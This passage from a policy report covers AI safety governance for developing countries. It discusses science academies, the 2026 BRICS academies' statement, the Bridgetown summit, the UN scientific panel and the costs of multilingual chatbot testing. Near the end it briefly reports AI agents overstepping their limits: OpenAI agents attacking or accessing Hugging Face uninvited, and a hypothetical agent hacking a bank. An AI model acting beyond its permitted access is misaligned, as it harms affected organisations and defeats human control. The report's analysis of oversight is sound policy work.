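The study's main limitation for public safety is that it examines how researchers can use AI well, and none of its four ratings measures whether a country can evaluate the AI that its hospitals and schools buy. The council could add this with little extra work, since it already has authors in 26 countries. It could ask each of them who in the country had tested an AI system for a public body in the past year, in which language, and whether the results were public. This third edition, which Canada's IDRC helped to fund, is the last, so the question would need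 a new project and probably a new grant.

### Are academies good advisers on AI?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from South Africa. The council of the Academy of Science of South Africa (ASSAf) appointed the panel that reviewed the academy, but the panel's five members included people from the American and Moroccan academies, and they reported a good deal of criticism. They relied mainly on interviews, and some interviewees knew the academy only slightly. The review covers the years before ASSAf began its work on AI.

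The first argument for academies is their independence. They don't sell AI products or run for election, and few of the other organisations that might judge an AI product are as free of commercial interests. South African law requires ASSAf to be independent, and one interviewee praised it for never avoiding a painful debate.

In practice, ASSAf's independence has limits. The government is its main funder, and the reviewers heard that this makes it very hard to contradict ministers. Some complained that the leadership consulted a senior official before acting, although the law did not require it. Chithambo and colleagues add that many of Africa's 28 merit-based academies are under government patronage. The academy's statement on the AI policy doesn't settle how independent it is, because the minister had already withdrawn the draft and criticising it carried little risk. A harder test would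 come if the academy found that a chatbot already used in public clinics gave dangerous advice.

The reviewers want ASSAf to raise more money from foundations and companies so that it can speak freely. Its earlier attempts at private fundraising had little success. For work on AI, foundations are the better choice because money from technology companies would replace one conflict of interest with another. But foundation support also ends. From 2004 to 2014, the Gates Foundation paid for a programme in which the American academies helped African academies advise their governments. ASSAf was prominent in it, but the reviewers heard that enthusiasm faded after it ended.

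Academies can also combine disciplines, which helps because the dangers of a maternity chatbot are partly medical, partly linguistic and partly technical. The South African steering committee on AI includes specialists in law, virology, education and philosophy, but only three of its 14 members are listed under AI or computer science. That count slightly understates the committee's knowledge of AI, because Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, listed under philosophy, is an expert on AI ethics. The committee is still better equipped to discuss the use of AI in universities than to find flaws in a model. Brazil's working group had several machine learning researchers, so a shortage of technical specialists is not inevitable.

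Eight of the 14 members work at three universities in or near Cape Town. Chithambo and colleagues found that ASSAf had too few Black members and too few from rural provinces and from the universities that apartheid had kept poor. Based on statistical models, equal representation appeared to be almost half a century away, although ASSAf's membership was more diverse than the country's professors as a whole. A committee with nobody from Limpopo is less likely to ask how an AI chatbot responds to people who write in Tshivenda.

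Most members are older, and one interviewee blamed this for their slow response to emergencies. Others pointed out that members are volunteers with their own teaching and research. One said the academy would have to pay to free up a member's time if it wanted faster work. The reviewers suggest drawing on the separate academy for young scientists, which seems particularly sensible for AI. Malaysia has done something similar. Its chapter in the International Science Council's study, *Advancing with AI at the fore* (Mohd Sharef, 2025), was written by a computer science professor who chairs the Malaysian academy's network of young scientists.

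ASSAf's reputation for slowness comes largely from the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people thought it was silent. One interviewee told the reviewers that everyone on the government's Covid advisory committee was a member of ASSAf, but that they were advising in other capacities. If so, the scientists were fast enough, and the government went to them directly. It can do the same with AI, but a committee that a minister has chosen and can dissolve has less freedom to publish an unwelcome conclusion. The UN's scientific panel on AI addresses the same problem differently, by having the General Assembly appoint its members.

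An academy's slowness matters less when it designs testing methods than when it judges chatbots. If it took two years to decide whether a chatbot was safe, the company would have replaced the model long before, but a good testing method can last for years. An academy could spend a year working out what counts as a harmful answer about pregnancy, how many graders each language needs and how to settle their disagreements, and every later test in the country could use the result. Its committees of doctors, linguists and statisticians are well suited to this work, and its practice of outside review would make the method more credible to a company that failed the test.

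Running the tests is a job for paid staff. With 680 questions and two graders for each answer, testing one chatbot in South Africa's 11 official spoken languages would take about 750 hours. Repeating the test every quarter would take 3,000 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. This would not cost much, but ASSAf's members were elected for their research rather than their ability to grade answers in languages such as Xitsonga, and few professors would volunteer to do it four times a year. The academy could write the method and review the results, while the ministry paid universities to do the grading.

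The state academies in China and Vietnam could do both, since their institutes already employ researchers. But they belong to the governments whose products they might have to criticise, and the Chinese academy's institutes also build AI models. Outsiders would have more reason to trust their results if the academies published the questions after each test and let scientists in another country regrade a sample of the answers.

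## The BRICS science academies' statement of 2026

In July 2026, science academies that had said little in their own countries about checking AI systems agreed on a joint statement about AI. Thirteen academies endorsed it, eight from BRICS members and five from BRICS partner countries. The statement is mostly about using AI for research and development. It also proposes a network that could compare AI tools, but there is no sign that anyone has set it up.

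BRICS is a political and economic group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and it has since admitted several other countries. Members take turns to chair it for a year. Their science academies also meet annually, and at their forum in Rio de Janeiro they warned of a "significant gap" in scientific collaboration and asked for a network on climate (MercoPress, 2025). The Indian National Science Academy describes the forum as a place for dialogue and for supplying evidence to BRICS's wider science programme, so the academies only advise the governments that make the decisions.

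### From draft to final text

India chaired BRICS in 2026, and its academy hosted the forum. Eleven academies met online in June to discuss a draft presented by Ambuj Sagar, founding head of the School of Public Policy at IIT Delhi. According to the news agency ANI's *BRICS Science Academies Forge AI Declaration for Global South Cooperation* (2026), Sagar pointed out that AI capacity is unequally distributed. The draft aimed to speed up discovery in fields such as drug development and climate modelling while sharing the benefits fairly.

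The five subjects of the final text were probably already in this draft. Alexei Trukhanov of the Belarusian academy told the June meeting that AI could transform materials science, health care, climate change, agriculture and disaster management (National Academy of Sciences of Belarus, *The NAS of Belarus took part in the BRICS Forum*, 2026). The final text covers the same subjects in the same order. The hosts had most likely chosen them before the other academies spoke, although *BRICS Science Forum 2026 Ends at IIT Hyderabad, AI Takes Centre Stage* (Saxena, 2026) presents them as an outcome of the July meeting.

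The table compares some of the academies' requests in June, as ANI and BioSpectrum India reported them, with what they agreed in Hyderabad.

| Academy | Asked for in June | In the final text |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ways to evaluate AI for bias, reliability and local context; open-source infrastructure | Benchmarking as a possible task for a network; nothing on open source |
| Ethiopia | University partnerships; joint work on cybersecurity and cross-border crime | University partnerships; cybersecurity as a task for each country |
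| Indonesia | AI for disasters, climate and farming | All three are focus areas |
| South Africa | Open-source models; attention to costs and social science | Some attention to jobs and inclusion; nothing on open source |
| Vietnam | Joint task forces, training and shared digital infrastructure | Joint research and training; no shared infrastructure |

The final text reflects requests for new uses of AI more fully than requests that would have committed countries to running something together. For example, ANI reported a consensus on shared computing infrastructure, but the final text lists computing among the capabilities that countries strengthen at home. It is unclear who wanted these changes or why.

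The Chinese request matters most for safety. With a joint way to evaluate reliability and local context, a health ministry could check whether a maternity chatbot built in Beijing or California works for women in Addis Ababa. The final text lists benchmarking last among the things a network might do.

### The five focus areas

The joint statement of the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) begins with the complaint that a few countries and firms hold most of the world's AI capability. The academies argue that BRICS countries have the scientists, data and growing digital infrastructure to develop AI suited to the Global South.

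In materials science, AI can predict which new compounds are worth making, so laboratories run fewer trial-and-error experiments on batteries, solar panels or drugs. In factories, it can predict when a machine is about to fail. The academies add that the data may be unreliable and that scientists still have to test new materials in the laboratory.

For climate research, the academies favour models that combine neural networks with the equations of physics. The network estimates processes that are too complicated to calculate directly, and the equations cover the rest. Machine learning can then turn coarse global results into local forecasts, which would help most where there are few weather stations. The academies call it essential to check such forecasts against observations, but observations are scarcest in those same places.

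In agriculture, the academies hope AI will raise yields and reduce the use of water and pesticide, partly through chatbots that advise farmers. In disaster management, AI could combine satellite, sensor and social data to give earlier warnings, translate alerts into many languages and find routes for supplies. The academies insist that the farming tools should complement human advisers, and they also want AI to complement existing civil defence systems. They don't call this a safety measure, but it is one, because if governments follow the advice, someone will still be there to help when a forecast or translation is wrong.

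The academies come closest to discussing safety when they write about health. Several member states already use AI to screen for tuberculosis and examine retinas. The academies warn that such systems can be opaque, biased or badly suited to local people, and suggest giving priority to "risk-based governance, test beds and multilingual models". Risk-based governance, as in Brazil's AI bill, means stricter rules for more dangerous uses. A test bed is a controlled setting, such as a single hospital, where staff try a system before others adopt it.

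The academies write twice that rules for AI must respect each country's particular circumstances. This principle allows Brazil to require impact assessments and India to rely on guidelines, but a country with no rules could also use it to justify having none. The academies also want governments to protect the privacy of personal and sensitive data.

### A network to compare tools

The academies propose one new institution, a BRICS AI Research and Innovation Network, which they call "one possible mechanism". It would connect the academies of member and partner countries and give them a platform for shared standards, ethical and regulatory guidelines, training, pilot projects, better data frameworks and benchmarking. The academies name no host, budget or starting date. Shekhar Mande, the Indian academy's president, had said in June that the forum "aspires to move beyond dialogue", but the proposal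 as worded goes little further than dialogue.

Benchmarking would be the most useful of the network's tasks. Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays finds 90 per cent of tuberculosis patients in trials abroad, and a country expects a similar rate at home but wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of confirmed patients whose X-rays it needs is:

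n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

It would also need X-rays from people without the disease, to count false alarms. A large hospital may already have enough of both in its records. Each country could run the program on its own X-rays and send the network only the numbers of missed patients and false alarms. Because patient records would stay in each country, the method would suit the academies' views on privacy and national control. If the program found 90 per cent of patients in Brazil but only 75 per cent in Ethiopia, the Ethiopian ministry would have good reason to refuse it, and countries with similar equipment should check their own results.

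Academies without their own research institutes would have to ask a hospital or university to do this work. BRICS could fund tests like this one through a new call under its joint research programme, which has already issued nine calls for projects, according to IANS's *India announces unanimous adoption of 'Chennai Declaration' at BRICS meet* (2026).

### Who endorsed it

The academies of eight BRICS member countries (Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) and five partner countries (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria and Vietnam) endorsed the statement. Kazakhstan and Malaysia joined after the June meeting.

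The list omits the academies of Iran and the United Arab Emirates, both BRICS members, and of Saudi Arabia, which BRICS invited to join in 2023 but which appears in only some lists of members. The reasons are not known. BRICS foreign ministers had failed to agree on a joint statement in May because of divisions over the Iran war, according to a post on the *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026), but there is no evidence that this kept any academy away. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reported that Iran and the Emirates did take part when the parliaments of BRICS countries backed fair access to AI in October.

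### What the academies left out

The word "safety" appears once in the statement, in a sentence about food. The academies mention "responsible and trusted AI development", but not dangerous capabilities, loss of control or incident reporting. Their warning about biased medical tools counts as safety work only under the broad definition of safety, which was disputed at the New Delhi summit. Even under that definition there is a large gap, because if an update made the tuberculosis program miss more patients, a hospital that noticed would have no one in other countries to report it to.

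One explanation is that the academies had other priorities. The forum's theme was AI for sustainable development, and the draft probably contained the five subjects from the start. Many researchers also see development as the natural emphasis for BRICS. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a Fudan University report, describes a development-first path.

Another explanation is that the academies left safety out so that they could all agree. All 13 had to accept every sentence, and their governments regulate AI very differently. *Political and legal aspects of BRICS cooperation*, a 2026 article, argues that BRICS countries are seeking an "overlapping consensus" on AI rather than a single set of rules. They can all support digital sovereignty, for instance, while each keeps its own laws. Incident reporting fits badly with this approach, because a government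 would have to tell the others about its own companies' failures.

The first explanation is stronger for the most severe risks. No academy is reported to have asked for anything on loss of control or incident reporting in June, so there was no such request to block. Unanimity also did not prevent BRICS leaders from mentioning safety in general terms. Their July 2025 statement on AI had already called for governance that reduces risks, and in September 2026 they agreed that AI should be safe. Unanimity better explains why the requests for joint evaluation and cybersecurity shrank, since those would have required countries to inspect one another's systems or share information about weaknesses.

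### The G7 academies' statement

The academies of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had been much more specific about safety two years earlier. In the G7 Science Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2024), eight academies wrote that as AI systems become more capable and harder to control, developers will need "formal safety guarantees" before releasing them. The academies also wanted strict standards for testing and for monitoring after release, ideally by independent bodies that also look for hidden biases. Society would decide what is unacceptable through regulators and democratic processes, and developers would have to show that their systems stay within those limits.

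The G7 academies took a more cautious view of open-source AI than the Chinese and South African academies did in June. They accepted that open models help public researchers and small companies, but pointed out that the public bears the risk of misuse. They wanted the same safety rules for open and closed systems.

The difference comes partly from the subject, since the G7 academies were writing about AI and society in general. Several of them also advise governments that can regulate leading developers directly, while among the BRICS academies mainly the Chinese one does. But the G7 academies also addressed some of the same concerns about development. They called for wider access to powerful computers and for research hubs run jointly by governments, a firmer commitment to sharing than the BRICS academies made.

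The G7 text has its own weaknesses. A formal guarantee usually means a mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits, but companies have continued to release large models relying on tests instead. The G7 academies also did not mention testing in different languages. A ministry in Malawi could follow all their advice and still buy a chatbot that understands "my waters have broken" only in English. If built, the multilingual models and local test beds proposed by the BRICS academies would be more useful to that ministry.

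### What BRICS governments took up

Saxena reported that the academies' text was due to be officially signed at the BRICS science ministers' meeting in August. The ministers adopted their own Chennai Declaration on 22 August, after discussions that included AI and high-performance computing, according to IANS. It is not clear whether anyone signed the academies' text there, and the ministers are not known to have approved the network.

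The national leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. Their declaration called for international cooperation to keep AI safe, secure, inclusive and reliable, according to Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026). The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* describes almost the same language in the document from the foreign ministers' meeting in May, before the academies had met, so the academies can't take credit for it. They also had a lot of competition for the leaders' attention, since the declaration, as printed in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), welcomes more than 400 BRICS meetings and engagements held during India's year as chair.

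At the summit, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, made proposals that went well beyond the academies' statement. He called for an international mechanism for the "independent scientific evaluation of AI", according to Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026). He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, principles for human control, and safeguards that become stronger as AI becomes more capable. The academies' network could do some of the scientific work, since benchmarking is already on its agenda, but only governments can make companies report incidents. There is no sign yet that BRICS has adopted the proposal.

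Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS countries, according to Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026). The Chinese and South African academies had asked for something similar in June, but the final text did not include it. Open models could help testers, but only if the community also pays people to do the testing.

Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, complained that the leaders recognised AI's risks but did nothing to restrain the development of frontier models, and called for a temporary, verifiable pause with independent evaluators inside the companies. BRICS could not have imposed a pause on American companies, but China could have offered to let outsiders inspect Chinese ones.

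China will chair BRICS in 2027 (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). If the Chinese Academy of Sciences hosts the next forum, it can put its request for joint evaluation into the first draft.

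## The Bridgetown summit and the UN scientific panel

Barbados's government and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. It raised some of the same ideas as Ramaphosa had two months earlier, when he asked BRICS to support independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. The summit produced a call for investment and a proposal for a common framework to manage AI risks, both non-binding. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on how countries can build AI capacity.

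### The summit and its call to action

More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, 谭 reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). According to Global Issues, the organisers had expected about 150, some online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The event was far smaller than the New Delhi summit, but safety was its main subject.

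The agenda included the proposed framework. A second round table dealt with access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. In a video message, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but needed to spread more quickly in the Global South (allAfrica, 2026). Spreading AI faster conflicts with keeping it safe unless testing grows as fast as use.

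The organisers kept military uses of AI off the agenda, but Guterres raised them, repeating his support for a ban on autonomous weapons and warning that only two countries and a few companies can turn AI into a weapon.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. No one had planned to negotiate a joint text. Although the title refers to AI safety, the reported appeal is mainly for money. It has no known signatories, amounts or deadlines, so it does not commit any foundation to invest.

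Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She probably meant the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, said the summit had heeded that call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

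### The risk management framework

Guterres asked UN member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and to develop it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

The framework would have six elements, which are easiest to understand when applied to the maternity chatbot. Shared safety measures would be precautions that every country expects, such as passing a woman to a midwife when she describes heavy bleeding. Under common approaches to testing, Barbados and Jamaica would ask comparable questions and grade the answers by the same rules, so that each could use the other's results. Guterres also wants common terminology, since one country might otherwise call a response a "serious error" while another calls it an "incomplete answer". Clear safeguards and standards would define what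 result counts as a pass, and a ministry could copy that definition into a contract.

Under basic transparency requirements, a company might have to disclose which model the chatbot uses and how the company tested it. Guterres wants more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents. If a nurse notices that the chatbot has recommended the wrong dose before a patient takes it, reporting the error can alert other clinics to the fault before anyone is hurt.

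Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models would cover dangers that a health ministry cannot test for, such as a model's ability to assist in cyberattacks. The last element is support for every country to put the other elements into practice.

Before the summit, UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". He described it as something countries could use to build national safety infrastructure, so each government would choose which parts to adopt. The American standards agency NIST published a document with almost the same name in 2023, also for voluntary use.

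This approach makes sense because governments can agree on a voluntary text much faster than on a treaty, and the United States had already told the New Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI. It would also give a country with no rules a template written with its circumstances in mind. But a template alone does not let a country evaluate advanced models independently. Barbados can copy a testing method into its own guidelines, but it cannot inspect an unreleased model in California unless the developer agrees or the US government orders it.

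A reporter raised this problem at the closing press conference by asking whether small states also need enforceable rules, according to the partial transcript in Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026). In his answer, Guterres blamed pressure from the fossil fuel industry for the collapse of the COP31 climate conference the day before. If he is right, binding rules on AI would also be hard to get, because the leading AI companies have at least as much to lose from regulation as fossil fuel companies do.

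### What a small state could enforce

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. During a public conversation with Guterres, someone asked her whether developers should compensate a Barbadian bank that their agents had hacked, and whether the island needed an emergency "kill switch" for their models. She answered yes to both, saying that the power to stop using a product "has to be a condition of the sale".

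Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so losing its business would matter little to most AI companies. It has the most control over what its own public bodies buy. A contract could require tests before clinics start using a product and after each significant update. This would let Barbados delay a model's use in its clinics, though not its worldwide release. The tests would need to include Bajan, the local English-based creole, because a chatbot that does well in standard English may still misunderstand a patient who writes as she speaks.

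A government can also realistically secure the right to cut off a product it buys. The contract can require the supplier to stop the service on request, and the ministry can keep control of the accounts and network connections so it can act without the supplier's help. Chatbots that people use privately are harder to cut off. The government could order internet providers to block one, but users could get round the block, and other services might run on the same model under different names.

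The switch would not help with the hacked bank, because an agent can attack from an American data centre whether or not Barbados has bought anything. The bank can disconnect its systems, but only someone with control over the agent can stop it. In July, American lawmakers sought the power to have dangerous AI tools switched off quickly, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The United States could enforce such an order because many leading developers have their staff and computers there. Barbados would have to ask the American government or the company to act. The UN framework could help at little cost by requiring each side to name an official who answers such requests at any hour.

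Making the developer pay would be even harder. The bank would first have to prove whose agent had attacked it, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's records. OpenAI took about two months to fully understand its agents' attack on Hugging Face. A Barbadian court could then order the developer to pay, but if the developer had no assets in Barbados, the bank would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Barbados could require companies that supply AI to its government and banks to agree in their contracts to carry insurance and accept the jurisdiction of its courts. But those contracts would not cover an attack by the agent of a company that does no business there.

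Small states would have more influence together. French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security he promotes, before entering a market. The European Union could credibly threaten to exclude companies that refuse, but Barbados alone could not. Mottley said that CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, had agreed to set up a commission to advise on a regional approach to AI. If all CARICOM members put the same test and cut-off clause into their contracts, a supplier that refused would risk losing the whole region's public business.

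Barbados also chairs the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of 77 countries that Mottley mentioned at the press conference. The forum deals with climate finance and is not known to have taken up AI, but companies would find it hard to ignore a purchasing clause that even half its members used.

Mottley said only governments willing to regulate and legislate can limit the concentration of power in AI. The voluntary framework discussed at her summit would not do this by itself, but small countries could turn its text into law.

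### Shared computing and the global fund

Participants in Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. In the simplest version, one country would house the chips, and universities and ministries across the region would share time on them over the internet. Pooling would keep the chips in use, whereas a small country that bought its own might leave them idle for most of the month.

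Language testing needs little of this computing power. The test of one chatbot in India's 22 official languages would produce about 15,000 answers. If each answer has 300 words and an open model on one chip produces 500 words a second by handling many questions at once, the test takes two and a half hours of computing, while the graders need 1,500 hours. Pools would help more with adapting models and with running chatbots day and night. Their members would need rules on whose work runs first, for example when a hurricane hits several islands and they all want forecasts on the same day.

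According to a United Nations text of one of his speeches, Guterres has also mentioned computing credits (prepaid time on a company's machines) as one way to pay for capacity. Credits are quicker to arrange than a regional centre, but they run out, and by then a ministry may have built its services around that company's systems.

The proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for a wider range of things. UN member states asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He replied with a 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, where AI is "nascent", to tier 4, the AI developers (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). An initial $1–3 billion would help a group of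 countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and some others reach tier 2. Governments and philanthropies would voluntarily contribute most of the core money.

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said the fund's target was $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). That is true only of the very largest companies. In July he was about to send the General Assembly his recommendations on the fund, and in November he still described it as proposed. It is unclear whether anyone has pledged money. The UN had expected pledges in Bridgetown, but neither Xinhua nor allAfrica reported any amounts.

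At the press conference, Guterres said the General Assembly had proposed the fund. Verum Signal, a fact-checking site, rated this "not supported" because Guterres had proposed it himself. Governments had asked for options but had not committed to paying for any of them.

Three billion dollars is little compared with the almost $500 billion that, according to Guterres, private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025, but it would be ample for testing. If the 134 countries in the developing countries' bloc at the UN formed groups of six, each with a ten-person testing office at the $500,000 a year assumed earlier, the 22 or so offices would cost about $45 million over four years. That is 1.5 per cent of the fund, excluding the cost of the tests themselves.

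Testing may not get even that much. The minimum capacity the fund is supposed to guarantee covers skills, computing, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation, so a government could spend its whole share on chips and training courses. Reserving 2 per cent of the fund for testing would prevent this without taking much from anything else.

### How the scientific panel works

The scientific panel first met in New York in March 2026, seven months after the General Assembly created it. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

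The panel writes a report each year and can publish thematic briefs on urgent subjects in between. It reviews existing research and does not run experiments, so it depends on what others have studied. If nobody has tested chatbots in a country's language, the panel can point out the gap but cannot tell that country's health ministry how dangerous the chatbots are.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also said that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but may miss the chance to prevent harm if they wait until the evidence is conclusive.

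Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI at the UN for the bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a panel like this needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that the two are in tension. Governments accept a body as legitimate when it responds to their priorities and represents different national circumstances. Its credibility depends on rigorous methods and the freedom to present evidence that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but if scientists work in complete isolation, governments may find their conclusions irrelevant.

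The UN's climate and biodiversity panels manage this tension by dividing the work. Governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The process is slow, taking the climate panel six to seven years per cycle and the biodiversity panel about three. The AI panel must report every year, and its thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

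Governments disagreed about how independent the AI panel should be. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a loose way for governments to guide its administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented one side in these talks, so others may remember them differently. Both sides had a reasonable case. A health minister is more likely to use a report that answers a question her government asked, but a government that can guide a panel can also try to steer it away from an embarrassing finding.

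The panel's independence from industry was less controversial, because companies fund so much AI research. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. They may know things about AI systems that outsiders do not, but the panel needs firm rules on when they must stay out of a discussion. The founding resolution does not explain how the panel should adopt such rules, whereas a meeting of all member states decides on them for the climate and biodiversity panels. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text.

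They also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. The UN was supposed to provide only administrative help, and governments preferred to draw on several agencies rather than Gill's digital technology office alone.

Speed is worth some loss of scrutiny in this field. Chatbot research published in 2025 described models that companies had replaced by 2026, so a seven-year cycle would be useless to a ministry choosing a chatbot. The panel could restore some scrutiny by publishing outside reviewers' comments on each brief a few weeks after its release.

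### The Geneva dialogue

The panel's co-chairs presented their first report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society discussed AI's risks and opportunities, the divide between countries, international cooperation and human oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

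Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This is hard to believe if taken literally, because developing countries had already helped to adopt UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. In 2024, the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries were in none of seven leading initiatives. Guterres's figure is close to that number and probably measures something similar. His figure is still good evidence that the dialogue reached governments that the earlier summits had missed.

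In his opening speech, published by the UN as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. His most specific proposal was a child safety pledge for companies. They would test any system accessible to children for risks to them, under independent oversight, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human support. The pledge would cover private use of chatbots, which government contracts cannot. But the last commitment works only where there is a helpline with someone who speaks the child's language.

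Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had by then nominated centres for the UN's new network on AI capacity-building. The dialogue is not known to have produced any binding commitments.

Three days before the Geneva meeting began, two coalitions of civil society organisations, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, criticised the direction of AI governance. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* says that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" and that the many summits on AI had failed to deal with its central problems. In the coalitions' view, people in the South provide the labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI, while a few American and Chinese companies keep the power and wealth. Because they wrote before the meeting, the coalitions were criticising earlier efforts and listing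 demands for Geneva, not assessing what happened there.

The coalitions demanded an end to "AI extractivism", accountability for companies, fairer rules on data, public investment in computing that the whole world can use, and "common but differentiated responsibilities". The last term comes from climate negotiations and means that all countries share a duty to address a problem, but those that contributed most to it and have the most money should do more.

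Applied to AI, that principle would oblige the United States and China to be the main contributors to something like the global fund, whereas Guterres's fund relies on gifts. The coalitions' version would be more dependable if governments accepted it, but the two countries that would pay the most have little reason to do so. The coalitions' demand for public computing has better prospects because the regional pools proposed in Bridgetown are a modest version of it.

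### The brief on capacity

The panel's second thematic brief describes three routes to AI capacity. A country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. The panel advises governments to start from the problem they want to solve, their resources and their national priorities, Xinhua reported. Frontier models are therefore not the only option, and the panel notes that their effect on economy-wide productivity remains uncertain. AI tools for specific tasks already have documented benefits in health and farming, according to the UN Innovation Network.

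For the maternity service, the first route means buying a company's chatbot, which is quick but leaves the ministry dependent on the company's updates. On the second route, a university might train an open model further on local midwives' answers and run it on rented chips. The ministry would gain control over the model but take on work the company would otherwise do, including new safety tests, because further training can weaken a model's original safeguards. Building a model from scratch gives the most control, but few health ministries could justify the cost.

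All three routes need data, skills, suitable computing power and institutions. The panel identifies data and its governance as the layer that is most valuable to reuse and receives the least investment. Chips soon go out of date, but data can be reused. For example, if a ministry collects 680 real questions from pregnant women and has midwives write the correct answers, it can use them to test this year's chatbot, next year's replacement and a competing product. It must keep them secret and update them when medical advice changes, but it does not have to start again.

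The panel's brief found that data was the most neglected investment, but at the summit the next day participants asked for pools of chips. The panel also thinks that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. A region with little money should therefore probably pay for its data first and rent chips until it has enough work to justify buying its own.

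The panel confirmed the gaps in performance and safeguards between languages that the African and Asian tests had found. It sees test sets developed with native speakers as a way for countries to measure these gaps. According to allAfrica's account of the brief, AI does much worse in some languages, including Caribbean creoles, and more than 1,000 languages already have foundations to build on.

Writing the questions and grading one chatbot's answers in 1,000 languages would cost about $1.8 million, or 0.06 per cent of the proposed global fund. This estimate uses the same assumptions as the one for India's 22 languages, including two graders for each language, and assumes about 180,000 hours of work at $10 an hour. Finding and training 2,000 qualified graders would be much harder than raising the money.

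### Can countries sidestep the risks?

The panel's most debatable conclusion is that countries can "sidestep many AI risks" by developing narrower systems or adapting open models while they prepare to benefit from AI more widely.

Narrow systems avoid some dangers. The Brazilian neural network that screens heart recordings for Chagas disease cannot send an email, become a lonely teenager's only friend or explain how to make a weapon. Its main failures are missed patients and false alarms, which a hospital can count. It is far easier to test than a chatbot that people can ask about anything.

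The same reasoning does not apply to every open model adapted for one task. A chatbot trained further on maternity advice may keep the underlying model's general abilities, and users can lead it off topic. Small open models also had some of the worst results in the Indian language tests. A ministry that adapts an open model gains control over the system but may need to do more safety testing than one that buys a leading commercial model.

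Choosing narrow systems also does not protect a country from how people elsewhere use more powerful ones. As Gill said before the summit, "These AI risks don't recognize borders". Hackers used Claude to steal Mexican taxpayer records, which they could have done whether or not Mexico's government used AI, and OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face uninvited. Workers at a call centre in Nairobi can likewise lose their jobs when a foreign client automates their work.

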